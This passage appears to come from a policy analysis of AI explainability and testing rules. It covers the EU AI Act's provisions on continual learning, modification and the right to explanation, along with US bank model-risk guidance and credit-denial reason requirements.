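Article 15 requires developers of systems that go on learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if staff follow the extubation network's advice to keep a patient on the ventilator, nobody finds out whether the patient could have breathed without it. A network that then learns from the record as though the advice had been right will reinforce its mistakes. Neither an explanation nor a test on the same records would reveal this, because neither includes the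 outcomes that were never observed.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a developer shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, though the FDA gives much more detail on what the plan should contain. In both cases, the developer avoids a new assessment by planning and documenting the change, and doesn't have to explain how the model's reasoning has changed.

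Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan could use this right, but a patient treated using the extubation network probably could not, because the article covers only uses on a particular list in the Act, and ordinary medical devices are not on it. The right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so people can hardly use it before December 2027.

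An explanation under Article 86 goes to one person after the decision, so it can't support an approval, but it could expose faults. If many applicants learn that a bank refused them because its records had their addresses wrong, they will complain, and the bank or its supervisor can then test how the model treats addresses.

### Banks and model risk

Banks have dealt with opaque models for longer than hospitals have, and bank supervisors have always asked them both to understand their models and to test them. The main American text was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance, which is also not binding. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly, so American banks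 have no equivalent text for the systems that are hardest to test.

SR 11-7 divided model validation into three parts, which remain the usual framework. Reviewers examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. The bank also monitors the model in use and compares its predictions with outcomes. The guidance never used the word "explainability", but reviewers can't judge a design that nobody understands. In practice, banks have therefore had to explain their models, though not by any particular method.

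The guidance also covered models that a bank buys from a vendor who won't reveal the code. For these, the bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output changes when the inputs change, and on comparison with other models. Both are behavioural tests, so supervisors treated a lack of insight into the model as a reason for more testing, much as EASA treats it as a reason for more safeguards.

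In *Managing explanations*, a non-binding paper from the Financial Stability Institute (which supports supervisors around the world), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss how well such rules fit modern AI. They find that few authorities have rules specifically on explainability, but that many general rules on models implicitly require it. They doubt that banks can satisfy these rules for complex models with methods such as SHAP and LIME, because the results can be inaccurate or unstable.

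They suggest that supervisors could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has other safeguards, such as close monitoring and human oversight. Supervisors would then demand less explanation in return for evidence of performance. Of the texts in the table, only the American exclusion for clinical decision support software clearly allows the reverse, where an explanation makes up for missing performance tests.

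Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. They suggest that supervisors could limit complex models to certain types of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model's result. Testing is often weakest for these models. If a bank lends to 200 companies that each have a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year, it should expect one default every five years, so a model that underestimates the risk by half could look accurate for decades. A fixed minimum is safer because supervisors don't have to wait for the outcomes or rely on an explanation that may be wrong.

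American lenders also have to explain to applicants why they were refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons, either straight away or on request. The reasons must be ones that the lender's scoring system actually used, so the law in effect requires faithfulness. But the official commentary on the rules allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how it counted against the applicant.

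A neural network makes even this short list hard to get right. If SHAP ranks income first and another method ranks length of residence first, the lender has to choose, and the applicant has no way to tell whether the choice was correct. The lender could check a reason by changing that input and running the model again. If a longer residence would not have changed the refusal, alone or together with the other reasons in the letter, the applicant could fix everything on the list and still not get the loan.
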